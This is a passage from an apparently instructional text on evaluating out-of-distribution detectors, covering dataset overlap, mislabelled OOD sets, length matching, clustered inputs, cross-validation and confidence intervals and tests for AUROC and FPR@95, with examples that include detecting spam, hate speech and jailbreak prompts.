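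Labels such as near-OOD and far-OOD also need a definition. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues group OOD images by content, with photographs of other objects as near-OOD and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. ImageNet's 1,000 varied categories make such a grouping ambiguous, so for ImageNet they call a dataset near-OOD if existing detectors do poorly on it. Near-OOD inputs are then harder to detect by definition.

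### One role for each input

Overlap between reference, development and evaluation data is easy to miss when datasets share a source. In a review of eleven earlier evaluations, Saghir found that one set of jailbreak prompts (attempts to get round a model's safety rules) repeated development data. The stored feature values of 175 ID inputs and 194 OOD inputs in this set exactly matched those of development examples, and another 17 ID inputs matched reference examples. This evaluation had the highest AUROC of the eleven, 0.811, and Saghir left it out of the summary.

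Overlap between the reference set and the ID evaluation inputs helps some scores more than others. If the reference set contains near-copies of these inputs, the inputs' kNN distance with $k=1$ is close to zero. In a representation with only a few dimensions, the same copies hardly change the mean or covariance, so Mahalanobis distance improves little. kNN distance could therefore outperform Mahalanobis distance solely because of the overlap.

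A search for identical texts or files finds exact duplicates. To find near-duplicates, such as two crops of one photograph, the researcher can look up the reference example closest to each evaluation input and inspect the closest pairs by eye.

Training and test sets can share OOD categories even when they share no images. Zhang and colleagues note that in the first version of their benchmark, some OOD categories available for training also appeared in the test data. A detector trained on those categories could learn to recognise them, which is ordinary classification. Version 1.5 keeps the training and test OOD categories separate.

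### ID objects under an OOD label

Some inputs labelled OOD are really ID. *In or Out?* (2023) examined the OOD datasets that researchers commonly use with ImageNet and found severe problems in most of them. In some, more than half of the images contained an object from an ImageNet class.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a share $c$ of the supposed OOD inputs are ID and score like other ID inputs. Each of them has an even chance of outranking a random ID input, so a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ appears to have

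$$A_{\text{measured}}=(1-c)A+\frac{c}{2}.$$

If half the inputs labelled out-of-distribution are actually in-distribution, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.85 score 0.725 and 0.675, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05. FPR@95 is distorted more. A perfect detector correctly accepts 95% of the mislabelled inputs, which gives it an FPR@95 of 47.5% instead of zero.

Contamination can also reverse a comparison, because mislabelled images are often unusual (the ID object may be small or in the background). Suppose detector A has a true AUROC of 0.90 and scores these images like ordinary ID inputs, while detector B has a true AUROC of 0.88 but wrongly ranks them as more OOD than 80% of ID inputs. If a fifth of the OOD set is mislabelled, A's measured AUROC is 0.82 and B's is 0.864, so B leads only because its errors on the mislabelled images are counted as correct.

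*In or Out?* introduced the NINCO image set as a remedy. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO contains 5,879 images from 64 OOD classes, and its makers checked every image by hand. Zhang and colleagues adopted NINCO for their benchmark. For CIFAR-10, they also removed 1,203 images from one OOD dataset and 1,305 from another because the images overlapped with the ID classes.

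Checking forty inputs by hand takes an afternoon at most. The person checking should see every input but not the scores. Someone who inspects only the OOD inputs with suspiciously low scores will remove only errors that lower the detector's measured performance. In the earlier example with ID scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5 and OOD scores of 0, 6, 7 and 8, dropping the 0 as "probably mislabelled" raises AUROC from 0.75 to 1.

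### Matching on length

Even when the labels are correct, ID and OOD inputs may differ in ways unrelated to the claim. In Saghir's development data, spam messages were on average 2.34 times as long as normal ones. Any score that rises with length will separate the two groups, even if it responds to nothing else about spam.

Saghir compared messages of similar length as follows.

1. Pool the ID and OOD inputs and divide them by token count into bins of roughly equal size. Use one bin for every ten inputs in the smaller group, up to ten bins.
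2. Drop any bin that contains only one of the groups.
3. In each remaining bin, keep all inputs of the rarer group and draw the same number at random from the other. A bin with 12 normal messages and 5 spam messages keeps 5 of each.
4. Compute one AUROC on everything that remains.
5. Repeat the draw with five random seeds and average the AUROCs.

The scores came from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Input-D²H combines the spread of a text's token vectors with their drift between layers. Input-TV is the average change in distance across layers. CED-1C compares distances for a text with and without other texts attached. The last row shows Saghir's own Mahalanobis distance over nine features.

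| Score | Spam, all inputs | Spam, matched | Jailbreak, all inputs | Jailbreak, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| CED-1C | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| Input-TV | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

On Spam, Input-D²H fell from first place to last, close to chance. Input-TV rose by almost 0.28, so the difference in length had been hiding a signal. The rows are not perfectly comparable, since the Mahalanobis distance excludes texts shorter than six tokens and the other scores keep them, but this can hardly explain changes this large. Varying the number of bins between 5 and 20 changed the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by at most 0.021 on any task.

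Matching the two classes by length shrinks the evaluation set. It kept only 30% of the Spam inputs, or 59 per class, and the matched AUROC applies only to lengths at which both kinds of message occur. On a second set of jailbreak prompts, matching reduced the inputs from 50 per class to 18, and the AUROC was 0.657, with an interval from 0.488 to 0.853.

A detector may legitimately score longer messages higher if spam is also longer in actual use, though counting tokens might then work just as well. It makes sense to report AUROC before and after matching on length, along with the AUROC of length alone. Matching on a feature that defines the anomaly, however, makes no sense. A set of toxic and harmless messages with equal numbers of insults would no longer test what a toxicity detector is for.

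Some properties are harder to match. The benign and jailbreak prompts in Saghir's data came from different collections, and matching their lengths does not remove differences in style or formatting. For image data, Zhang and colleagues exclude two popular OOD datasets whose images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. They also include at least one near-OOD dataset from the same source as the ID data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for instance, are both subsets of one larger image collection.

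### Useful features with a backward score

Length matching did not correct every ranking. The hate speech AUROC mentioned earlier was 0.444 (interval 0.405 to 0.492), which is below chance. It was measured on 251 length-matched messages per class.

The nine features did carry information about hate speech, since the linear classifier reached 0.644 on the same messages. Saghir had trained the classifier on labelled, length-matched development examples of toxic conversations and hate speech. For toxic conversations, the classifier reached 0.656 and the distance score reached 0.457, though the interval for the distance score (0.374 to 0.540) included chance.

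The distance score failed even though the classifier could detect the OOD inputs from the same features, because those inputs were tightly clustered, as described in the previous section. The classifier's AUROC alone would have shown that detection was possible with these features, but not that the distance score could do it.

The result did not depend on one choice of features or one model. When Saghir repeated the feature selection four times, each time leaving out the labels of the task being evaluated, all four tasks kept their AUROCs on the same side of 0.5. Across five language models and four tasks, 19 of 20 AUROCs stayed on the same side, and the other was exactly at chance. But these checks reuse the same four tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether other kinds of OOD input would also be scored backward, which would take new data to test.

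### Opening the test labels once

New data are most convincing if the researcher has settled everything before seeing any results. Besides the scores themselves, a written protocol should fix:

- the definition of ID and OOD, the exclusions and the number of inputs per class;
- the matching rule and its random seeds;
- the main measure and how to compute its interval;
- the result that would count as success.

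Saghir's test on Civil Comments had two stages. The first used 500 comments per class and gave an AUROC of 0.478, with an interval from 0.449 to 0.506, which was inconclusive. Saghir then froze a protocol for the dataset's official test portion and doubled the sample to 1,000 comments per class before extracting any features. After matching, 872 per class remained, and the AUROC was 0.467, with an interval from 0.448 to 0.487.

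A second attempt after an inconclusive first one calls for some caution, because repeated attempts make a striking result more likely by chance. Saghir reports both stages without pooling them and gives a p-value of 0.004 after correcting for the two attempts. The reversal is probably real but small, since the harmless comment scored higher than the toxic one in only about 53% of pairs. The AUROC was 0.496 before matching, so the reversal appears only among comments of similar length.

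The other frozen test used tweets, with irony as the OOD class. Saghir fixed the features, model, score direction and criteria for success before scoring the test data. With 310 tweets per class, the distance score reached 0.435 (interval 0.396 to 0.474), and a classifier trained on other labelled tweets reached 0.614 (interval 0.579 to 0.660). Saghir had also specified one possible remedy in the protocol, the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours. To count as a success, it had to reach at least 0.65 and beat the original distance score by at least 0.10, but it reached only 0.415. Saghir reported the failure and did not try another score or dataset in response.

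Of the ten earlier evaluations that remained after Saghir excluded the overlapping one, five showed no reversal, with intervals entirely above 0.5. These included two datasets of texts sorted by topic (0.687 and 0.792) and one of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input (0.711). The other five were inconclusive, and some were probably too small to give a clear result. One had only 14 matched inputs per class and an interval from 0.376 to 0.801. Backward rankings are a risk to check for in each new task, but these results give no reason to expect them in most tasks.

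If someone finds a bug after opening the labels, they should fix it and report the results before and after. But changing a setting because the result was disappointing turns the evaluation split into development data. A later section covers the overoptimistic results this causes.

### Inputs that share a template

A split can contain far fewer independent examples than rows. A researcher might write 20 prompt templates and fill each with ten names, take several scans of each patient, or record many frames from one robot episode. If a detector flags one prompt from a template as anomalous, it will probably flag the others.

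At one extreme, inputs within a group are no more alike than inputs from different groups, and each counts fully toward the sample size. At the other extreme, inputs within a group are identical, so the real sample size is the number of groups. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, which deals with patients from the same medical practice, points out that measuring more than one member of an identical group brings no advantage.

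The design effect covers the cases in between. Take a group of $m$ values, each with variance $\sigma^2$, where any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their sum consists of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)r\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

For independent values it would be $m\sigma^2$. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of inputs $n$ by it gives the effective sample size:

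$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

For 200 prompts from 20 templates, $m$ is 10.

| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Effective number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 138 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the 200 prompts are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. Writing ten more prompts for each template would double the total to 400 but raise the effective number only to 38. Using more templates would help far more, since 200 prompts spread over forty templates, with five prompts each, would have an effective number of 67.

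The formula assumes groups of equal size. For unequal groups, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the average size if sizes vary little, or the largest size as a cautious choice. These can give very different results. If 19 templates have 5 prompts each and one has 105, the average size is 10, which gives an effective number of 36, while the largest size gives about 4. Adding up the covariances group by group gives about 7.

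The design effect is only an approximation for AUROC. AUROC is the average, over OOD inputs, of the fraction of ID inputs that each one outranks, so $r$ should be the correlation between these fractions within a template. This means $r$ can differ between two scores on the same prompts. ID inputs may also come in groups, with their own correlation. If each template produces both ID and OOD prompts, a template that raises all its scores raises them for both kinds of prompt. These shifts partly cancel, so the formula may overstate the loss. Development data can give a rough estimate of $r$. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations in practice fall between 0 and 0.20, but the correlation for prompts that differ by a single word could well be higher.

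Saghir's intervals treat every text as independent, though Saghir acknowledges that repeated authors and shared sources could make this wrong. Dependence would widen an interval by roughly the square root of the design effect. The intervals for irony and Civil Comments would include 0.5 only with a design effect of about 2.7 or more, which would take a lot of repetition. The hate-speech reversal is the least secure of the three, because a design effect of 1.4 would be enough, and three tweets per author with a within-author correlation of 0.2 would produce it.

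It is better to account for groups in the analysis than to correct for them afterwards. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for groups of related questions in language-model tests, and warns that some published intervals for reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such tests, resamples whole groups instead of single inputs. Both methods need to know which template, patient or episode each input came from, so the split should include that column from the start. They also need enough groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 and notes that with 11 to 20 groups (20 templates would be at the upper end), tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

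### Folds for scarce data

Dividing a few dozen OOD inputs among three separate datasets leaves few in each. Cross-validation lets each input serve in more than one role, but only one at a time. It splits the data into parts called folds, and each fold serves once as the evaluation split while the rest are used for fitting and tuning.

Ordinary cross-validation would put images of the same OOD class into several folds, so a detector that learns from labelled OOD examples would be tested on classes it was trained on. To avoid this, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues spread each ID class evenly over the folds but place each OOD class entirely in one fold. Detectors that never use OOD labels don't need this precaution, but a comparison that includes both types should use the same class-based folds for every detector.

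Suppose there are 200 ID inputs and 40 OOD inputs, four from each of ten classes. With five folds, each round uses 40 ID inputs and the 8 OOD inputs from two classes for evaluation, and the other 160 ID inputs and 32 OOD inputs for reference and development data. After five rounds, every input has been scored once. Computing AUROC within each round and then averaging is safer than pooling the scores, because distances from different reference sets are not on exactly the same scale. If ID inputs share templates or patients, those with the same template or patient also have to stay in the same fold.

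Urrea-Castaño and colleagues tested their scheme, DCV-ROOD, by running eight detectors, including Mahalanobis and kNN distance, on eleven pairs of image datasets, with and without OOD examples in training. They averaged the results of 100 random splits and called the average the benchmark truth. They then ran the cross-validation ten times and checked whether it found the same significant differences between detectors.

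For AUROC at the 0.05 level, differences that were significant in the benchmark were also significant in an average of 9.2 of the 10 runs. Where the benchmark had no significant difference, an average of 0.9 of the 10 runs showed one. For the share of OOD inputs caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, the figures were 9.8 and 2.0. The scheme came close to the conclusions of a much more demanding procedure. However, the image collections contained thousands of images each, so the experiment does not show how well the scheme works with 40 OOD inputs. The 100 splits also all came from the same collections, so their average can serve as ground truth only for those images.

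Cross-validation rounds share much of their fitting data, which limits the conclusions the results can support. With five folds, any two rounds share three of the four folds they use for fitting, so an unusual group of ID inputs affects most rounds in the same way. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues mention that models trained on very similar subsets raise the variance of the estimate. Repeating the whole procedure with new folds adds even less information, because it reuses the same inputs.

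Ten runs of five folds give 50 AUROCs. Dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{50}$, as if they were independent, gives a small standard error, and a thousand runs would bring it close to zero with the same 40 OOD inputs. This standard error measures how precisely the researcher knows the average over ways of dividing these inputs, but gives no information about how another 40 would score. The same limitation applies to the five random seeds in Saghir's length matching, which select different subsets of the same messages. Saghir explicitly does not count them as independent replications.

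## Putting an error bar on one AUROC

In the running example, Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.80 on 40 ID and 40 OOD inputs. Another 80 inputs from the same two sources would give a somewhat different value. The standard error is the standard deviation of AUROC over repeated splits of this size, with the model, the reference set and all settings held fixed. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval.

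### 1,600 pairs from 80 inputs

If the 1,600 pairs behind the AUROC of 0.80 were independent trials, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/1600}=0.01$, and the interval would run from 0.78 to 0.82. That interval is far too narrow, because each pair shares an input with 78 others.

Using every pair makes the estimate less noisy than matching each OOD input with a single ID input, although Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, describe it as "merely a convenience". The standard error has to account for the inputs that pairs share.

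### The Hanley-McNeil formula

For $m$ OOD inputs, $n$ ID inputs and an AUROC of $A$, the squared standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}.$$

- $A(1-A)$ is the variance of a single pair's result, which is 1 if the order is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- $Q_1$ is the probability that two random OOD inputs both score higher than the same random ID input. If sharing an ID input made no difference, this would equal $A^2$, so $Q_1-A^2$ is the covariance between two such pairs. Each pair shares its ID input with $m-1$ others.
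- $Q_2$ is the probability that one random OOD input scores higher than two random ID inputs. $Q_2-A^2$ is the covariance between two pairs with the same OOD input, and each pair has $n-1$ such partners.

A researcher with the individual scores can estimate $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ by counting. Someone who knows only the AUROC can use a shortcut,

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A},$$

which holds exactly when the scores of both groups follow exponential distributions. For the two scores in the running example it gives:

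| | Mahalanobis distance | kNN distance |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| $A(1-A)$ | 0.160 | 0.192 |
| $39\,(Q_1-A^2)$ | 1.040 | 1.548 |
| $39\,(Q_2-A^2)$ | 2.773 | 3.191 |
| Sum | 3.973 | 4.932 |
| Standard error | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| 95% interval | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

The standard error for Mahalanobis distance is five times the naive 0.01, so the 1,600 pairs carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. Both scores clearly beat chance, but the overlap between their intervals does not settle which one is better. Both scores are computed on the same 80 inputs and their errors tend to be correlated, so a test of the difference has to include their covariance.

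Assuming exponential distributions makes little difference in this example, though it may seem odd for a distance score. Two Gaussians with equal spread and an AUROC of 0.80 would give a standard error of 0.049. In Hanley and McNeil's own data, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale, and the AUROC was 0.893. Counting $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from the ratings gave a standard error of 0.032, and the exponential shortcut gives 0.033.

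The shortcut needs only the AUROC and the two class sizes, so a reader can use it on a published result that has no error bar. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a meta-analysis, used it to fill in missing standard errors. It warns that these estimates may be too small where one patient contributed several lesions.

### DeLong's variance from each input's win rate

The shortcut gives the same standard error to every score with an AUROC of 0.80 on this split, regardless of which inputs are misranked. Suppose 32 OOD inputs score above every ID input and the other 8 score below every ID input. The AUROC is again 0.80, but it depends entirely on how many of the sampled OOD inputs are the kind that scores below every ID input. The true standard error should be larger than 0.050.

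*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced a method that captures this. It starts by computing a win rate for each input. For an OOD input, this is the share of ID inputs that score lower. For an ID input, it is the share of OOD inputs that score higher. Ties count as one half. Averaging the win rates over either the OOD inputs or the ID inputs gives the AUROC.

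An average of $m$ independent values has a squared standard error equal to their variance divided by $m$. DeLong's formula applies this to each class and adds the results:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{s_{\text{OOD}}^2}{m}+\frac{s_{\text{ID}}^2}{n}.$$

Here $s_{\text{OOD}}^2$ is the sample variance of the OOD inputs' win rates (with $m-1$ in the denominator), and $s_{\text{ID}}^2$ is the same for the ID inputs.

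In the example with 8 hidden OOD inputs, 32 OOD inputs have a win rate of 1 and 8 have a win rate of 0, so the variance of the OOD win rates is 0.164. Every ID input has a win rate of 0.8, so the ID variance is zero. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.164/40}=0.064$, and the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.93.

In the four-against-four example from the introduction, the ID scores are 1, 2, 3 and 5 and the OOD scores are 4, 6, 7 and 8. The OOD win rates are 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, and the ID win rates are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75. Each set of win rates has a variance of 0.0156, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.0156/4+0.0156/4}=0.088$. If the OOD score of 4 becomes 0, the OOD win rates are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and every ID win rate is 0.75. The AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.75 and the standard error nearly triples, to 0.25. For these changed scores, the Hanley-McNeil shortcut would give a standard error of only 0.18.

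A list of win rates is useful in itself. If one or two OOD inputs have win rates near zero and the rest are near one, the researcher can examine the inputs with low win rates to find out what they have in common.

### The stratified bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. It treats the observed inputs as a stand-in for the two sources and draws new splits from them.

1. Draw $m$ scores at random from the $m$ OOD scores, putting each one back before the next draw. Some inputs will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
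2. Draw $n$ scores from the $n$ ID scores in the same way.
3. Compute the AUROC of this resample.
4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times.
5. Sort the resulting AUROCs. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

A stratified bootstrap draws from each class separately, which keeps the class sizes as the researcher set them when building the split. If there are very few OOD inputs, drawing from the pooled inputs could produce a resample with no OOD inputs, for which AUROC is undefined.

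Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use this procedure with 10,000 resamples. Their detector passes an image backwards through a generative model that turns random noise into images, then checks whether the result looks like Gaussian noise. On 10,000 ID images from CIFAR-10 and 26,032 OOD images of house numbers, it reached an AUROC of 0.946, with an interval from 0.943 to 0.949. With 40 images of each kind and the same AUROC, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives an interval of about ±0.05 instead of ±0.003.

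The bootstrap also works for quantities without a convenient formula. *TriScore* (2026) reports an average over ten OOD sets, each compared with the same ID images. The ten AUROCs are not independent, since an unusual draw of ID images would shift all of them. To account for this, each resample includes a new draw of the ID images and a separate draw from each OOD set. For one network the average was 62.14 (on a scale to 100), with an interval from 61.90 to 62.40. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) also uses the resamples to draw a band around the whole curve. It takes the percentiles separately at each false-positive rate, so the 95% level applies to each point, not to the whole curve.

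On a tiny split, the bootstrap has few scores to resample. In the four-against-four example with OOD scores of 0, 6, 7 and 8, a resample's AUROC depends only on how often the 0 comes up in four draws, so it can take just five values. In 32% of resamples the 0 doesn't come up and the AUROC is 1. The 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 1. More resamples would not help, because they would all draw from the same four OOD scores.

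When several inputs share a template or patient, the bootstrap should draw whole groups. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, which deals with repeated tests on the same pigs, simulated the ordinary bootstrap, which ignores such groups. When results within a subject were strongly related, its intervals contained the true AUROC in only 63% to 82% of cases. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied texts grouped by author, but for measures such as recall rather than AUROC. When each author had written a moderate number of texts, drawing authors and then texts within each drawn author was more accurate than drawing authors alone. With only a few texts per author, the two-stage version gave intervals that were too wide.

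### Logit intervals and their coverage

A method's coverage is the share of its 95% intervals that contain the true AUROC. We can measure it in simulations, where we know the true value.

Symmetric intervals have an obvious problem near 1. In the original four-against-four example, 0.94 plus or minus 1.96 times 0.088 gives 0.76 to 1.11, and no AUROC exceeds 1. Cutting the interval off at 1 hides the problem without fixing it, because the lower limit is also too high. The usual remedy is to compute the interval on the logit scale, which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line:

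$$\operatorname{logit}(A)=\ln\frac{A}{1-A},\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{logit}}=\frac{\text{SE}}{A(1-A)}.$$

The limits of the interval lie 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\operatorname{logit}(A)$, and $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts each limit $\ell$ back to an AUROC. For Mahalanobis distance in the running example, $\operatorname{logit}(0.80)$ is 1.386 and its standard error is 0.311. The limits are 0.776 and 1.997, which convert to 0.68 and 0.88. The interval for kNN distance becomes 0.62 to 0.83. Both intervals are one or two points lower than the symmetric versions. The interval for the four-against-four example changes far more, from between 0.76 and 1.11 to between 0.44 and 0.997, and no longer excludes chance.

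Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, simulated 10,000 datasets per setting. With 20 inputs per class and a true AUROC of 0.9, the untransformed interval that the statistics package SAS reports covered the true value in only 89% of datasets, while the logit interval covered it in about 95% to 96%. With 100 or 200 inputs in total, the logit interval's coverage stayed at roughly 95% for every AUROC they tried. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) also found accurate coverage for DeLong's variance on the logit scale with as few as 63 inputs in total.

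The standard error can also be inaccurate. Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, compared Hanley-McNeil, DeLong and an older formula in simulations with 10 to 150 inputs per class. With at least 25 per class and continuous scores, all three came close to the true standard deviation. With 10 per class, their estimates tended to be too small, and the error grew as the score separated the classes better. When scores could take only four to eight values, Hanley-McNeil gave larger standard errors than DeLong, often too large. OOD scores can take this few values when, for example, a language model rates each input from 1 to 5.

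Simulation studies disagree about the effect of unequal spread. In the simulations by Kottas and colleagues, the median coverage of the logit interval dropped to 89% when the positive class varied less than the negative class, and it was also well below the nominal level when the positive class varied more. But DeLong's variance assumes nothing about spread, and in Cleves's simulations the standard errors were accurate with 25 or more inputs per class, even when one standard deviation was twice the other. OOD inputs can be much more tightly clustered than ID inputs, as Saghir's hate-speech messages were, and a researcher with such data would do well to run simulations that match it.

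Kottas and colleagues also propose an interval that needs only a pocket calculator:

$$A\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{0.75N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the total number of inputs. For Mahalanobis distance it gives 0.70 to 0.90, the same as Hanley-McNeil. They recommend it for classes of similar size, and for about 50 inputs in total they widen it by $1/(2N)$ on each side.

The makers of MedCalc, a statistics program, recommend a "binomial exact" interval instead. This interval is exact for the proportion of successes in independent trials, but AUROC is not such a proportion because it compares two groups. In simulations by Kottas and colleagues, the interval's coverage for AUROC was decent but not exact, ranging from 92% to 98% depending on the true value.

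The choice of interval method may not matter much when the smaller class has ten or more inputs and the AUROC is well below 1. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), on credit ratings, describes an earlier experiment that drew small samples from a huge set of borrowers. Even with ten defaulters, bootstrap and normal-approximation intervals differed little and contained the value from the full data. DeLong's standard error on the logit scale is a sensible default for a small split, with the bootstrap as a check. If the two differ a lot, a handful of inputs probably determine the result.

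### A perfect AUROC on a small split

Suppose all 40 OOD inputs had scored higher than all 40 ID inputs. The AUROC and every win rate would be 1, and both DeLong's method and the Hanley-McNeil shortcut would give a standard error of zero. Every bootstrap resample would draw from the same two separated groups and have an AUROC of 1, so the bootstrap interval would run from 1 to 1. The logit interval would not exist, because the logit of 1 is infinite.

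The interval has zero width because all these methods estimate variation from the errors in the sample, and this sample contains none. The true AUROC could still be below 1. If 5% of all OOD inputs from this source score below every ID input, the true AUROC is at most 0.95. A sample of 40 OOD inputs would still contain none of these inputs with probability $0.95^{40}$, or 13%, and a sample of ten would contain none 60% of the time.

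A lower limit follows from a simple argument. Match each OOD input with a different ID input before looking at the scores. This gives 40 pairs that share no inputs, so they really are independent, and each is in the right order with probability $A$. All 40 are right with probability $A^{40}$. A 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so the lower limit $L$ solves $L^{40}=0.025$, which gives 0.912. In general, with $k$ as the size of the smaller class,

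$$L=0.025^{1/k}.$$

This calculation uses only 40 of the 1,600 pairs, but the limit cannot be much higher without further assumptions. If 8.8% of all OOD inputs score below every ID input and the rest score above every ID input, the true AUROC is 0.912 and a perfect result on 40 OOD inputs has a 2.5% probability.

Two of the intervals that Kottas and colleagues examined also have a lower limit below 1 when the AUROC is 1. The Wilson interval, designed for proportions near 0 or 1, has a lower limit of $N/(N+3.84)$. Their own interval with the widening term has a lower limit of $1-1/(2N)$.

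| Inputs per class | Independent pairs | Wilson | Widened calculator interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.975 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.988 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.994 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The last column is too optimistic to use here. Its good average coverage in the simulations is almost no evidence of how it performs on perfect samples, because these were very rare. With 20 inputs per class and a true AUROC of 0.9, only 14 of 10,000 datasets were so well separated that the logit interval failed. The Wilson limit is a reasonable compromise if the scores of both groups vary smoothly. The limit from independent pairs holds whatever the scores look like, and it is the one to report if the detector may completely miss some kinds of OOD input.

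A similar-looking result can be harmless when the test set is large. Bomatter and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.999 for one baseline, with an interval from 0.999 to 0.999. The ID test data alone contained 26,032 images, so the interval is too narrow to show at three decimals.

### The permutation test against chance

A permutation test checks whether the observed AUROC could plausibly have arisen if the ID and OOD labels were unrelated to the scores. It keeps the scores fixed, reassigns the labels in every possible way with the same class sizes, and computes the AUROC each time. The p-value is the share of assignments whose AUROC is at least as far from 0.5 as the observed one. The test needs no standard error and no assumption about the distribution of the scores, so it also works when the AUROC is 1.

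With three ID and three OOD inputs, there are 20 ways to choose which three scores get the OOD label. One gives an AUROC of 1 and another gives 0, so even a perfect result has a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10, and no detector can reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

| Inputs per class | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
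| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

A one-sided test, which counts only high AUROCs as evidence, halves these values. It is valid only if the researcher fixed the direction of the score in advance.

The four-against-four example shows how misleading the standard error can be at this size. Its AUROC of 0.94 is almost five DeLong standard errors above 0.5, which would correspond to a p-value below one in a million. But 4 of the 70 assignments give a result at least as extreme, so the permutation p-value is 0.057.

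With 40 inputs per class there are about $10^{23}$ assignments, too many to list, so a program draws a random selection. If $r$ of $B$ random assignments are at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is $(r+1)/(B+1)$. With $B = 9{,}999$, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0001. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) points to a similar floor for bootstrap p-values and uses DeLong's method for its tests, but keeps the stratified bootstrap for its intervals.

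For continuous scores, a normal approximation is accurate enough at this size. If the labels are irrelevant, AUROC has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}},$$

which is 0.065 for 40 and 40. Mahalanobis distance, at 0.80, is 4.6 of these above chance, and kNN distance, at 0.74, is 3.7 above. Either result would be very surprising from a useless score.

The test's null hypothesis is that ID and OOD scores have the same distribution, which is a stricter condition than an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the OOD scores all cluster tightly at the median of the ID distribution. The true AUROC is 0.5, but the distributions differ, and with 40 inputs per class the test would give a p-value below 0.05 in about 8% of splits instead of 5%. When the spreads differ this much, a DeLong interval is the better way to check whether AUROC differs from 0.5.

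### Why FPR@95 is less certain

FPR@95 depends on a threshold that the researcher estimates from the ID inputs, and the estimate is poor when the split is small. With 20 ID inputs, the threshold that accepts 95% of them accepts 19, but it may accept a very different percentage of future ID inputs.

Twenty random ID scores divide the ID distribution into 21 gaps, and each gap holds 1/21 of future ID inputs on average. A threshold at the 19th score has 19 gaps below it, so it accepts 90% on average, not 95%. The probability that it accepts less than a share $p$ equals the probability that at least 19 of 20 inputs fall in the lowest $p$ of the distribution:

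$$20\,p^{19}(1-p)+p^{20}.$$

At $p=0.75$ this is 2.4%. Solving for 2.5% and 97.5% gives the range in the first row.

| ID inputs | Accepted in the split | Future inputs accepted, on average | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 90.5% | 75% to 99% |
| 40 | 38 | 92.7% | 83% to 98% |
| 200 | 190 | 94.5% | 91% to 97% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 94.9% | 93.5% to 96% |

A threshold that accepts 83% of ID inputs and one that accepts 98% let through very different shares of OOD inputs. If ID and OOD scores are Gaussian with equal spread and the AUROC is 0.80, the true FPR@95 is 68%. With 40 ID inputs, error in the threshold alone can move the share of OOD inputs accepted to anywhere from 41% to 83%. Estimating that share from only 40 OOD inputs adds an error of about 14 points either way. The 95% interval for AUROC on the same split was 20 points wide.

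If a paper treats OOD as the positive class, the same table applies with the number of OOD inputs (often the smaller class) in the first column.

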